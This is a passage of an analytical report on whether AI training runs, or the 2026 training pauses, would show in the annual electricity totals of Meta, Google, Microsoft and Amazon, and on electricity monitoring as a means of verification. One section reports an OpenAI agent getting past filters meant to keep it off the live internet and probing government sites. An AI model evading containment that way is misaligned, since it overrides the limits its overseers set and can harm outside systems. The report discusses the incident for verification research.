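Meta used 18.4 TWh of electricity in 2024, an average of 2.1 GW. *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%* (Harder, 2026) reports that Meta's electricity use rose by 35% in 2025, which implies a total of about 24.9 TWh. That is a little over half of Google's 2025 total, so the same training run would be a larger share of Meta's total.

The figures for 2020 to 2024 come from Meta's *2025 Environmental Data Index* (2025), which also gives the electricity used at each of Meta's own data center campuses. The 2019 figure can only be estimated from a shareholder proposal, listed by the investor network PRI, that put the increase in Meta's electricity use since 2019 at 200%. Meta used about 5.1 TWh in 2019 if that increase runs to 2023, or about 6.1 TWh if it runs to 2024.

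| Year | Company total (TWh) | Data centers (TWh) | Growth in total (TWh) | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 5.1 or 6.1 | – | – | – |
| 2020 | 7.17 | 6.97 | – | – |
| 2021 | 9.42 | 9.12 | 2.25 | 31.4% |
| 2022 | 11.51 | 11.17 | 2.09 | 22.2% |
| 2023 | 15.33 | 14.98 | 3.82 | 33.2% |
| 2024 | 18.42 | 18.06 | 3.10 | 20.2% |
| 2025, implied by 35% growth | about 24.9 | – | about 6.4 | 35% |

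Rounding in the 35% leaves the 2025 total uncertain by about 0.09 TWh either way. A restatement of 2024 electricity use would change the 2025 total more. If Meta lowered its 2024 figure by 1%, as Google probably did with its own, the 2025 total would fall by 0.25 TWh, slightly more than a 100 MW run uses in 90 days.

The water method used above for Amazon can also be tested on Meta, which publishes its data centers' electricity use, water use and water efficiency. For 2024, the method gives 23.6 TWh, but Meta's data centers used 18.1 TWh. It overestimates their electricity use by 30% to 75% in every year from 2020 to 2024. If it were equally wrong for Amazon, the estimate of 90 TWh would fall to between 51 and 69 TWh, still at least twice Meta's total.

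### The reference runs beside Meta's total

| Reference run | Share of 2024 total | Size beside 2024 growth | Share of 2025 total | Size beside 2025 growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW for 90 days | 1.2% | 7.0% | 0.9% | 3.3% |
| 1 GW for 90 days | 11.7% | 70% | 8.7% | 33% |
| 1 GW for a year | 47.5% | 283% | 35% | 136% |

A year-long run at 1 GW would have been close to impossible for Meta in 2024, because it would have left 9.7 TWh for everything else, about what the whole company used in 2021. Even the 90-day run would have taken nearly half of Meta's average power while it lasted, leaving 1.1 GW for the rest of its operations, including three of the world's most popular apps.

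The 2025 figures are less conclusive. If all the electricity for a year-long run had been new, Meta's other use would have fallen by 2.3 TWh, which is hard to believe. On the 70% assumption used earlier, the run would have added 2.6 TWh and other use would have grown by 3.8 TWh, as much as Meta's total use grew in 2023. On the same assumption, the 90-day run would have added 0.65 TWh, a tenth of the total growth in 2025.

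Meta used more electricity in 2025 than its past growth suggested. Increasing the 2024 total by 26.7%, the average growth rate of the previous four years, gives a forecast of 23.3 TWh, about 1.5 TWh too low. A 90-day training run at 700 MW would account for the difference if Meta would not otherwise have used any of that electricity. But the same method, with one year's less data, would have been 1.3 TWh too high for 2024, and errors of this size in both directions are normal for a series that grows as unevenly as Meta's. New data centers are a simpler explanation for the excess, and Clancy (2026), in *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset*, attributes the 35% rise in 2025 to them.

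An accounting change may also have exaggerated growth in 2023. That year Meta moved emissions from overhead electricity at leased data centers from scope 3 to scope 2, without adjusting earlier years. The electricity it reported for leased sites doubled, from 1.1 to 2.2 TWh. If the company total had previously left out that overhead, and leased sites had a PUE between 1.3 and 1.54, the change added 0.5 to 0.8 TWh, at least twice what the 100 MW run uses. Alphabet treats the same kind of electricity the opposite way, so a run in a leased building would count almost in full at Meta but only in part at Google.

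### What a run would be at one campus

Meta's 18 listed campuses used 14.9 TWh in 2024, or 81% of the company's total. Meta's campus figures go back to 2020, so an outsider can see how much each campus's electricity use grew. Microsoft's single-location figures cover only one year and less than half of its total.

| Campus | 2023 (TWh) | 2024 (TWh) | Change (TWh) | Average power in 2024 | Share for 100 MW, 90 days |
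|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prineville, Oregon | 1.38 | 1.73 | +0.35 | 197 MW | 12.5% |
| Altoona, Iowa | 1.24 | 1.59 | +0.34 | 181 MW | 13.6% |
| Eagle Mountain, Utah | 0.79 | 1.12 | +0.33 | 127 MW | 19.4% |
| New Albany, Ohio | 0.79 | 0.52 | −0.27 | 59 MW | 41% |
| DeKalb, Illinois | 0.14 | 0.37 | +0.23 | 43 MW | 58% |

None of these campuses could have hosted a 90-day run at 1 GW in 2024. The run would have used 25% more electricity than Prineville, the largest, used all year.

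A 100 MW run would have used a large share of any campus's annual electricity, but ordinary growth was just as large. Six campuses each grew by more than the 0.216 TWh that such a run uses in 90 days, and a seventh, Stanton Springs in Georgia, grew by almost exactly that amount. Someone looking for a new 100 MW run could not tell from the list which of the seven hosted it. Eagle Mountain had grown by 0.27 to 0.33 TWh in each of the last three years, which is consistent with Meta steadily adding buildings and servers.

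Outsiders can infer a little more from a campus whose electricity use hardly grew. Forest City, in North Carolina, used only 0.03 TWh more in 2024 than in 2023. If a 100 MW run had taken place there in 2024 and not the year before, the campus's other work would have had to shrink by 37%. Meta could have moved that work elsewhere, but it would have been a big change for a campus whose electricity use had stayed between 0.49 and 0.60 TWh since 2020.

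New Albany's decline is harder to interpret. The campus used 0.27 TWh less in 2024 than in 2023, equivalent to a 126 MW load for 90 days. The drop could have come from a training run that took place in 2023 and not in 2024, the removal of old servers to make room for new ones, or a decision to move work to another campus. Water use at New Albany rose by 19% in the same year, but that doesn't show which explanation is right.

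The other 19% of the total is less informative. Leased data centers used 3.07 TWh in 2024, 0.88 TWh more than the year before, and Meta reports them as a single line. It reports smaller facilities, which use less than 0.1 TWh a year, on a separate line that fell by 0.23 TWh. Some of the growth at leased sites may therefore come from facilities that crossed the threshold and moved into the leased line. A leased site that went from 0.09 to 0.11 TWh would add 0.11 TWh to that line, although its use rose by only 0.02 TWh.

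### Prometheus and Hyperion

Meta's older campuses took years to reach their present size. Gallatin, in Tennessee, used 0.006 TWh in 2022, 0.12 TWh in 2023 and 0.36 TWh in 2024. Meta's two largest AI projects are far larger. Prometheus, in Ohio, was planned to exceed 1 GW when it opened in 2026, according to Energy Central's *Meta AI Buildout Needs 2 GW of New Gas-Fired Electricity*. Hyperion, in Louisiana, began as a 2 GW project. In July 2026 Meta raised the plan to 5 GW (ServerNews, *5 ГВт за $50 млрд*, 2026) and the budget from $10 billion to $50 billion (Baeza Garcia, *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center*, 2026).

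Meta's operating capacity is less clear than its planned capacity. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026), a post on Meta's engineering blog, describes the first phase of Prometheus as part of the infrastructure behind Muse, the company's new family of AI models. That phase may be well short of the planned gigawatt. Hyperion's 5 GW is a construction target, not its current power draw.

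The table below assumes that each planned figure covers the whole site, including cooling, and that the site averages three-quarters of it.

| Planned capacity | Electricity in a full year | Compared with Meta's 2025 growth | Compared with Meta's 2025 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW (Prometheus) | 6.6 TWh | 1.0 times | 26% |
| 2 GW (Hyperion, first plan) | 13.1 TWh | 2.0 times | 53% |
| 5 GW (Hyperion, current plan) | 32.9 TWh | 5.1 times | 132% |

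One site the size of Prometheus could thus use as much electricity as Meta added in all of 2025. Prometheus itself probably accounts for little of that increase, since it was due to open in 2026. At its full planned size, Hyperion would use more electricity than all of Meta did in 2025.

If Prometheus went steadily from zero to 1 GW of capacity during 2026, it would use about 3.3 TWh that year and 6.6 TWh in 2027. Meta's total would therefore rise by another 3.3 TWh in 2027 even if Meta added no chips there that year. That increase is one and a half times what a 1 GW run uses in 90 days.

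The power plants that supply these sites are another outward sign. Harder reports that the utility Entergy is seeking to build seven gas-fired units in Louisiana, totaling more than 5,200 MW, to serve Meta's data centers. Ohio regulators have approved a 200 MW gas plant just for Meta. If the Ohio plant ran at full output all year, it would supply Meta with 1.75 TWh, or 7% of the company's 2025 total. Meta drew more than 99% of its electricity from the grid in 2024, so its published figures would show a supply of that size from outside the grid.

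### Detecting a new site and detecting a run

Outsiders can usually use satellite images, permits and power-supply documents to detect a gigawatt site before it opens. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026), which uses Epoch AI's data, showed 76 large AI sites in operation and 20 under construction in November 2026. Once a site that Meta owns is running, Meta's list of campuses should show its electricity use, because the company reports every online data center it owns.

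None of this shows what the chips are used for. Meta's *2025 Sustainability Report* (2025) lists three purposes for the company's AI investments: ranking content, helping advertisers reach customers, and building new generative AI products. A large new site could train a frontier model for three months and then answer users' questions for the rest of the year, or it could spend the whole year ranking posts and choosing advertisements. Ranking systems also need training, so even separate totals for training and inference would not show how much electricity went to a frontier model.

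As assumed earlier, a 1 GW site draws 75% of its capacity in training and 70% when it serves users. Training for 90 days instead of serving users would therefore raise the site's electricity use for the year by only 0.11 TWh, or less than 2%. Opening the site adds more than 6 TWh to Meta's annual total, even if no training run takes place there.

Meta's campuses averaged less than 200 MW in 2024, and Prometheus is planned for more than 1 GW. That increase is still important because it makes possible a training run that no single Meta campus could have hosted before. But the clearest public link between Prometheus and a particular family of models comes from Meta's own blog post, and electricity data could not have revealed that link.

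### A wait of almost eleven months

Meta published its figures for 2025 on November 19, 2026, 323 days after the year ended. It announced the previous report sooner, on September 12, 2025, 255 days after the end of 2024 (Meta, 2025).

The wait is much longer for a run early in the year. The electricity for a run that began on January 1, 2025, and ended 90 days later first appeared in a published total almost 20 months after the run finished. If the power draw of Meta's fleet kept growing at 35% a year, it rose from an average of 2.8 GW in 2025 to about 4.3 GW when the report came out. A one-gigawatt run would have needed 35% of the fleet's average draw in 2025, but only 23% of its draw when the report came out.

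Meta's annual electricity totals lag well behind other evidence about Prometheus. Meta announced the site's planned size in mid-2025 and described its first phase in October 2026. A month later, it published its electricity use for 2025, the year before the site's planned opening. Meta will probably publish its 2026 total, the first that should include a substantial amount of electricity for Prometheus, between September and November 2027.

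## Whether the training pauses of 2026 would show in annual figures

Annual totals can't confirm that a training run took place, but a halt might be easier to see, because a large load would disappear from a fleet that was otherwise growing. OpenAI and Anthropic held back frontier training in 2026 and gave approximate dates. An outsider can use those dates to calculate the most electricity each halt could have removed from the totals.

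### What OpenAI and Anthropic halted

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run got through a gap in the filters meant to keep it off the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause ended 11 days after the incident, on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

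Most of the affected work probably stopped for less than 11 days. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI decided to halt development hours after a disclosure on Friday, September 25. Training resumed about six days later. OpenAI didn't announce the restart until October 23, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so anyone relying on the two announcements would have guessed that the halt lasted four weeks.

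OpenAI had also halted some training during the summer, after a cyberattack on the AI startup Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. On August 18, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

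On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

### The most electricity each halt could remove

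The most electricity each halt could have saved is the run's power multiplied by the hours lost. This limit assumes that the chips and their cooling drew no power during the halt. The table gives the limit per gigawatt of run power.

| Halt | Length | Most electricity removed per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September, wider halt only | about 6 days | 0.14 TWh |
| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | 11 days | 0.26 TWh |
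| OpenAI, summer, reinforcement learning | 14 days | 0.34 TWh |
| Anthropic, November to January | at least 42 days | 1.01 TWh |

Neither company appears to have published how much power its halt affected. The forecasts cited earlier, of 5 to 6 GW of OpenAI capacity at the end of 2026, imply roughly 4 GW in late September if capacity grew at a constant percentage rate during the year. If half of that was still for research and development, and that half ran at three-quarters of its capacity, OpenAI's research computing drew about 1.5 GW. Switching all of that research computing off for 11 days would have saved about 0.4 TWh. The actual pause covered only the most capable models.

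Even the upper limits are small compared with the total electricity use of the companies that host these developers. The lower of the two, 0.26 TWh, is 0.7% of what Microsoft used in fiscal 2025, and two reasonable forecasts for Microsoft's fiscal 2026 differ by almost nine times that 0.26 TWh. The higher, 1.01 TWh, is 1.1% of the 90 TWh estimate for Amazon's data centers, and rounding alone makes that estimate uncertain by about 11 TWh.

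A construction delay could have the same effect. Amazon added more than 1.2 GW of data center capacity in the last quarter of 2025. If 1.2 GW of data centers ran at three-quarters of capacity, opening them 12 days late would remove about as much electricity as an 11-day halt of a gigawatt run, and opening them 47 days late would match a six-week halt.

### Idle chips and other work

The real fall in electricity use was probably much smaller than these limits, because chips that stop training usually keep drawing power. Even idle chips need some electricity, as do the servers, network switches and cooling around them. An owner can switch the equipment off, but has little reason to if it expects to restart within days.

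Chips freed by a pause can also take on other work, which reduces the electricity saved. If chips average 75% of their rated power in training and 70% on their next-best job, as assumed earlier, a chip that changes jobs still draws 93% of what it drew before. The table below also assumes, purely for illustration, that idle equipment, with its share of overhead, draws 30% of the power it drew during the run.

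| What the chips from a 1 GW run do during the halt | Fall over 11 days (TWh) | Fall over 42 days (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| All switched off | 0.26 | 1.01 |
| All idle | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| Half idle, half on other work | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| All on other work | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The reduction in annual electricity use depends much more on how many chips were reassigned to other work than on how long the pause lasted. A six-week pause with every chip reassigned reduces electricity use less than an 11-day pause with half of the chips idle.

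OpenAI had other uses for its chips in September. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on September 11 that heavy use of the company's Astra model had strained its computing capacity. OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to keep serving existing ones. A company turning away paying customers would want to use any chips not needed for research.

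But moving a research cluster to customer service takes some preparation, and OpenAI didn't know how long the pause would last. It said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, according to Condon. Some chips may therefore have stood idle for days. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed its research workloads one by one and let each resume when it was safe, moving safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first. If it did the same in September, power use would have recovered gradually.

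The new safeguards also use computing power. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the model use it monitors. If the monitoring runs on additional chips, each gigawatt of monitored use adds about 0.2 GW of demand, which over 55 days uses as much electricity as an 11-day halt of a one-gigawatt training run could save. If it runs on chips that were already busy, it mostly displaces other work, and total electricity use hardly changes.

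Anthropic knew in advance that its delay would last at least six weeks, so it had more time to plan other uses for its chips. According to Rojas, Amodei wrote that smaller-scale research continues and will let the company make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. That statement is about progress toward the next model. It doesn't show whether electricity use fell, because Anthropic could keep every chip busy with small experiments and still finish the model weeks late.

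It is also unclear what the chips would have done in November without the delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on their later training stages anyway. Nothing public settles this, although Amodei describes the delay as "very substantial" in a race where US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the commenter is right, the delay may have barely changed Anthropic's electricity use. The drop in use would be closest to the full 1.01 TWh per gigawatt if Anthropic had reserved new chips for the run and left them switched off until January.

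### A fall divided between companies and years

Both developers use several hosts, so a halt affects several companies' totals. Some of the fall in electricity use, at sites such as Stargate Abilene or Colossus 2, may not appear in the totals of Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta.

If OpenAI's September pause stopped a gigawatt of computing, half at Microsoft and half at Abilene, and all the equipment stopped drawing power, Microsoft's total electricity use would fall by 0.13 TWh, or 0.36% of its fiscal 2025 use. The other half of the reduction would be at Abilene, whose electricity Microsoft doesn't count in its total.

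An outsider could try to recover the whole fall by adding the hosts' totals, but this would also combine the errors in their forecasts. The growth-rate forecasts above missed by about 1.5 TWh each for Microsoft and Meta. If forecasts for two hosts typically miss by that much and the errors are independent, the forecast for their combined total typically misses by about 2.1 TWh. A six-week halt of a gigawatt run could remove at most about half that amount.

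A delay also moves electricity use from one year to the next. Suppose Anthropic had planned a 90-day run at 1 GW from November 20 and instead starts it on January 1, six weeks later.

| Start of the run | Electricity in 2026 (TWh) | Electricity in 2027 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| November 20, 2026 | 1.01 | 1.15 |
| January 1, 2027 | 0 | 2.16 |

If the chips would be off when not used for this training, the delay lowers the host's 2026 total by 1.01 TWh and raises its 2027 total by the same amount. Growth from 2026 to 2027 therefore increases by 2.02 TWh, twice the electricity that moved. Someone who saw only that growth might think the developer had sped up its training. The effect would be smaller if Anthropic's later runs were also delayed by six weeks, because some of their electricity use would move from 2027 into 2028.

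For a host whose fiscal year runs from July to June, as Microsoft's does, the run would fall within the same fiscal year with or without the delay. The delay would then not change the annual total, even if the chips were off for the whole six weeks.

OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's delay both fall in Microsoft's fiscal 2027, so neither could affect the company's published electricity totals before mid-2028 if it reports on its usual schedule.

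### What electricity monitoring would need to show a halt

The pauses have made verification a practical concern for developers. Anthropic has said that a coordinated pause would hold only if there were a credible way to show that the leading labs had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

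Researchers who study such agreements have proposed using electricity data as evidence. Of the ten verification methods that Wasil and colleagues list, energy monitoring is among those a country could use with little or no cooperation from the country it suspects, along with satellite imagery, whistleblowers, customs data and financial intelligence. The other methods require more access, such as inspections of data centers and developers, or rules for the chips themselves. The aim is to detect unauthorized training runs and data centers, so the relevant measure is the power use of particular sites. The same is true of most proposals Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed.

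How much a pause lowers an electricity figure depends on the place and time interval the figure covers. Suppose a site that draws a steady 1 GW has a single training run, which stops for 11 days and then resumes. The table gives the fall in each figure, using the same assumptions about idle chips and other work as before. The last row adds the site to a company that uses 37 TWh a year, as Microsoft did in fiscal 2025.

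| Electricity figure | Fall if all the chips are idle | Fall if all do other work |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly, one site | 70% | 7% |
| Monthly, one site | 26% | 2.4% |
| Yearly, one site | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Yearly, whole company | 0.5% | 0.05% |

Hourly readings from the site could show the drop in electricity use from idle chips on the first day. A monthly figure would still show the drop clearly, unless new equipment came online at the same time. In the site's yearly figure, the drop is about as large as an ordinary estimation error, and in the company's total it is smaller than Google's probable restatement for 2024.

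Company totals lack nearly everything these proposals depend on. Microsoft's and Meta's figures for single locations meet the condition about place for part of their fleets, but those figures are also yearly. The reporting rule ARI wants would help when chips move from training to serving users. For an 11-day pause to show, companies would also have to report much more often than once a year.

Even with better electricity data, the right-hand column of the table would be hard to interpret. A 7% fall in a site's hourly power could mean that a run had stopped, that it had entered a different stage, or that some servers were under repair. Electricity data is therefore more useful when combined with evidence about what the chips are doing.

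Anthropic has started to provide some evidence of that kind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation requiring embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, and says the company has already begun working with some. If their access includes Anthropic's cluster schedules, they could check in January whether pretraining had started and on how many chips. Hourly power readings from the same sites would then provide an independent check on what Anthropic told them.

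## The four companies compared: share, growth and reporting error

A 90-day training run at 1 GW would use about 9% of Meta's yearly electricity, 5% to 6% of Google's or Microsoft's, and probably 2% to 4% of Amazon's. The three right-hand columns of the table below give each reference run's electricity use as a percentage of the company's yearly total, then as a percentage of that total's growth in the latest year.

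| Company | Total (TWh) | Average power | Growth (TWh) | 100 MW, 90 days | 1 GW, 90 days | 1 GW, one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2025 | 43.6 | 5.0 GW | 11.8 | 0.50% / 1.8% | 5.0% / 18% | 20% / 74% |
| Microsoft, fiscal 2025 | 37.0 | 4.2 GW | 7.2 | 0.58% / 3.0% | 5.8% / 30% | 24% / 122% |
| Amazon, 2025 (inferred) | about 90 | about 10.3 GW | 9–25 | 0.24% / 0.9–2.4% | 2.4% / 9–24% | 9.7% / 35–97% |
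| Meta, 2025 | 24.9 | 2.8 GW | 6.4 | 0.87% / 3.3% | 8.7% / 33% | 35% / 136% |

Amazon's row is based on water figures and covers only data centers. If the company's true total were 60 TWh, the 90-day gigawatt run would use 3.6% of it, still the smallest share of the four. Part of the difference between Google and Microsoft arises because their reporting years cover different months. The same run would use 5.2% of the 41.5 TWh estimated earlier for Microsoft in calendar 2025, almost the same share as at Google.

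A table comparing the companies' electricity use also needs the right line from each report, because the companies publish energy totals that include fuel and heat. EY lists 44.05 TWh of energy for Alphabet in 2025, which is 0.46 TWh more than its electricity. The gap is 0.44 TWh in Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026). Meta's 2024 energy total, converted from gigajoules, is 0.22 TWh more than its electricity. Each gap is at least as large as the electricity a 100 MW run uses in 90 days.

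Figures used as substitutes for the electricity total can be further off. Microsoft's renewable electricity matched its total exactly from fiscal 2022 to 2024, but was 2.49 TWh lower in fiscal 2025, after the company stopped counting one kind of short-term renewable certificate. Emissions don't track electricity closely either. Microsoft's share of emissions from the grids that supply it, in proportion to its use, rose by 21% in fiscal 2025, while its electricity rose by 24%. Applying the 21% to the previous year's electricity would have given a total 1.0 TWh too low. The same method would have given too high a total for Meta, since Clancy reports that emissions from its electricity use grew by almost 38% in 2025, while the electricity itself grew by 35%.

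### Forecast error at Google and Meta

The method used for Microsoft, which averages past growth rates, can be repeated for the other two companies that publish totals. Google's electricity grew by an average of 20.7% a year from 2021 to 2024:

forecast for 2025 = 32.18 TWh × 1.207 = 38.9 TWh

Google used 43.6 TWh, so the forecast was 4.7 TWh too low. With the restated total for 2024, about 31.8 TWh, the forecast would have been 5.3 TWh too low. A restatement of less than 0.4 TWh increases the error by 0.6 TWh because it lowers both the starting point and the average growth rate.

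The next table repeats the test for three years, each time using all the growth rates since 2020 that were available. Positive numbers mean the company used more electricity than forecast.

| Year (fiscal for Microsoft) | Google (TWh) | Microsoft (TWh) | Meta (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, from two growth rates | −0.8 | −0.01 | +0.7 |
| 2024, from three | +2.2 | −0.8 | −1.3 |
| 2025, from four | +4.7 | −1.5 | +1.5 |

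Google's excess in 2024 almost certainly did not come from a 1 GW training run, although it happens to match what such a run uses in 90 days. The largest single AI site in Epoch AI's records had a capacity of 237 MW in August 2024, so Google would have needed to link several sites of that size for one run. Ordinary growth is a far more likely explanation.

Meta's excess in 2023 may come from a change in how it accounted for leased data centers that year, rather than from computing. The change may have added 0.5 to 0.8 TWh, which would explain nearly the whole excess. It would also have raised the average growth rate used for the 2024 forecast, adding about 0.3 of the 1.3 TWh by which that forecast was too high.

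No simple method works best for both companies. Assuming that Google and Meta would each repeat their 2024 growth rate in 2025 gives an error of 2.7 TWh for each company. That is smaller than the average-rate method's error for Google but larger than its error for Meta, and it is more electricity than the 90-day gigawatt run uses.

Another option is to forecast one company's electricity use from another's growth. Google published its 2025 figures almost five months before Meta did. Applying Google's 37% growth to Meta's 2024 total would have come within 0.4 TWh of Meta's 2025 total, but the same method would have missed by 1.1 TWh for 2024 and 2.0 TWh for 2023. It was more accurate for 2025 because growth sped up at both companies. If larger training runs had caused some of the increase at both, the forecast would have included that part as normal growth.

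The error for a single year can be small by chance, so the table below also uses the 95% prediction interval described for Microsoft. For 2025, the interval is 33.6 to 44.2 TWh for Google and 19.1 to 27.6 TWh for Meta. Each column gives the power a 90-day run would have to draw to use as much electricity as the quantity named in the heading.

| Company | Forecast error in 2025 | Middle to edge of the 95% interval | Growth in 2025 |
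|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.2 GW | 2.5 GW | 5.5 GW |
| Microsoft | 0.68 GW | 1.6 GW | 3.3 GW |
| Meta | 0.70 GW | 2.0 GW | 3.0 GW |
| Amazon (inferred) | – | – | 4–12 GW |

Amazon's forecast error can't be calculated because outsiders can infer only two yearly totals. For the other three companies, the error depends less on the size of the fleet than on how regularly it grows. Google used 18% more electricity than Microsoft, but its forecast error was more than three times as large. Meta's fleet is about two-thirds the size of Microsoft's, but a training run would need about the same power to match either company's forecast error.

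A 1 GW run exceeds the 2025 forecast error at Microsoft and Meta but is well inside the 95% interval at all three companies. Google's actual total was also inside its interval, but only 0.6 TWh below the upper edge. Its electricity use grew more that year than in any previous year.

These thresholds assume that all the run's electricity is new. Under the 70% assumption, only 30% is new, so the run would need more than three times the power to match the forecast error. It would need about 2.3 GW at Microsoft or Meta, and 7.3 GW at Google, which is more than Google's whole fleet drew on average.

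The forecasts for 2026 are likely to be poor as well. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that capital spending by five large technology companies exceeded $400 billion in 2025 and will rise by another 75% in 2026. Past growth rates don't reflect that spending. For Google, the average of five growth rates gives a 2026 forecast of 53.9 TWh, while repeating the 2025 rate gives 59.7 TWh. The 5.8 TWh difference is what a 2.7 GW training run would use in 90 days. For Meta, the two methods differ by 1.6 TWh.

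### Why growth is the weaker test

A training run can use much less electricity than a company adds in a year and still be noticeable. Suppose a company's use has grown by 10 TWh every year for five years, then grows by 12.16 TWh in a year that includes a 1 GW run lasting 90 days. The run accounts for only 18% of that year's growth, but the extra 2.16 TWh would be obvious because the other 10 TWh fit the trend. If a company's use instead rises by 3 TWh one year and falls by 3 TWh the next, with no clear pattern, the same run would be indistinguishable from the usual variation, even though the company has no long-term growth.

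A training run has to be compared with the forecast error, which is the actual growth in a company's electricity use minus the growth an outsider expected. Google's use grew by 11.4 TWh in 2025, measured from the 2024 total as first published. The average-rate forecast accounts for 6.7 TWh of that, leaving 4.7 TWh unexplained. At Meta, it accounts for 4.9 of 6.4 TWh, leaving 1.5 TWh. Microsoft's use grew by less than forecast, so there was no excess for a run to explain.

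For fast-growing companies, the comparison with growth can't distinguish between a possible run and an impossible one. The power at which a 90-day run equals a year's growth follows from the growth rate:

run power ÷ average fleet power = (365 ÷ 90) × growth rate ÷ (1 + growth rate)

At a growth rate of 33%, the right-hand side is 1, so the run would need as much power as the whole fleet draws on average. Google and Meta both grew faster than that in 2025. A 90-day run that used as much electricity as their growth would have needed 5.5 GW at Google, where the fleet averaged 5.0 GW, and 3.0 GW at Meta, where it averaged 2.8 GW. At Microsoft, which grew more slowly, the run would have needed 79% of average fleet power. Any 90-day run these companies could realistically have carried out would therefore have used less electricity than their growth, so this comparison can't show whether one took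 place.

### Which uncertainties could mask a run

The table ranks the main sources of uncertainty by size in terawatt-hours, largest first. The figures for estimated sites are the illustrative ones given earlier, not published amounts.

| Source of uncertainty | Google | Microsoft | Meta | Could mask 100 MW for 90 days (0.216 TWh)? | Could mask 1 GW for 90 days (2.16 TWh)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
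| Forecast error, 2025 | 4.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes | At Google only |
| Boundary changes | 1.1–1.6 | Not published | 0.5–0.8 | Yes | No |
| Restatements | 0.25–0.48 | 0.53–0.65 | None known | Yes | No |
| Estimated sites | 0.23 | 0.53 | Not published | Yes, barely at Google | No |
| Rounding | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 | 0.09 | No | No |

Every source of error except rounding could hide the 100 MW run. Only Google's forecast error is large enough on its own to hide the 90-day run at 1 GW. Google's reporting errors could reach 2.3 TWh if the three largest were all at the top of their ranges and in the same direction. If they were independent, they would combine to about 1.7 TWh. An outsider could therefore probably detect the 1 GW run despite the reporting errors if they knew exactly how much electricity Google would have used without it, but no outsider knows that.

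The answers change if only 30% of the run's electricity is new. The gigawatt run would then add 0.65 TWh in 90 days, which is less than the forecast error at any of the three companies and less than the boundary change at Google. Microsoft added about the same amount to its fiscal 2021 total in a restatement. The 100 MW run would add 0.065 TWh, less than the rounding in Meta's 2025 total.

A training run that draws 1 GW for a year would use more electricity than any figure in the table, if all of that electricity is new. If 30% is new, the run adds 2.6 TWh, and only Google's forecast error is larger than that. Microsoft's and Meta's 2025 errors are smaller, but the added 2.6 TWh would still fall within their 95% intervals.

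Boundary changes affect calculated growth only when they fall between the two years compared, but definitions can also differ within a single year. New Project Media puts Google's 2025 on-site generation at 0.02 TWh, whereas subtracting purchased electricity from the total leaves 0.11 TWh. The difference may be on-site generation that isn't renewable. It is small, but equals 40% of what the 100 MW run uses.

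Restatements are easier to deal with because the original figures can sometimes be recovered from a later report. Microsoft's latest report lists corrected electricity totals for fiscal 2020 and 2021, but its renewable electricity figures for those years still equal the totals it first published. The difference between the two lines is the size of the correction, so a reader doesn't need the older reports.

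Rounding is the second-largest source of uncertainty for Amazon, at about 11 TWh, although it is the smallest for the other companies. The largest is the assumption about water use at colocation sites. Amazon could remove both uncertainties by publishing one number. Calculating a forecast error would require several more years of totals.

### One run's share in 2030

Whether runs become easier to notice depends partly on whether they grow faster than the fleets around them. For a run of fixed length, the calculation is:

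yearly change in gross share = growth in run power ÷ growth in fleet electricity

Epoch AI's growth rate for the power of a training run is 2.2 times a year. Google's fleet electricity use has grown by a factor of 1.24 a year on average and 1.37 in the latest year. At these rates, a run's share would rise by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8 a year. Microsoft's and Meta's latest growth rates are between Google's two rates. Google's average is close to its longer record. TechRadar reports that its data centers used an estimated 4 TWh in 2014 and 30.8 TWh in 2024, or growth of about 23% a year.

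A 150 MW run lasting 90 days would have used 0.74% of Google's electricity in 2025. If these growth rates continued for five more years, that share would rise to between 8% and 13%. A run in 2030 would draw 7.7 GW, within Epoch AI's forecast of 4 to 16 GW for the largest runs. While it lasted, it would use between a third and a half of Google's average fleet power. The share can't keep rising at that pace for long, because a run would need the entire fleet's power by about 2031 or 2032.

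The IEA expects data centers' electricity use to double from 2025 to 2030, growing about 15% a year, and that of AI-focused data centers to triple, growing about 25% a year. The table shows the share of each company's electricity that a 90-day run would take at each end of Epoch AI's forecast if all four companies' totals triple, at 25% a year.

| Company | Total in 2030 (TWh) | Average power | Share for 4 GW | Share for 16 GW |
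|---|---|---|---|---|
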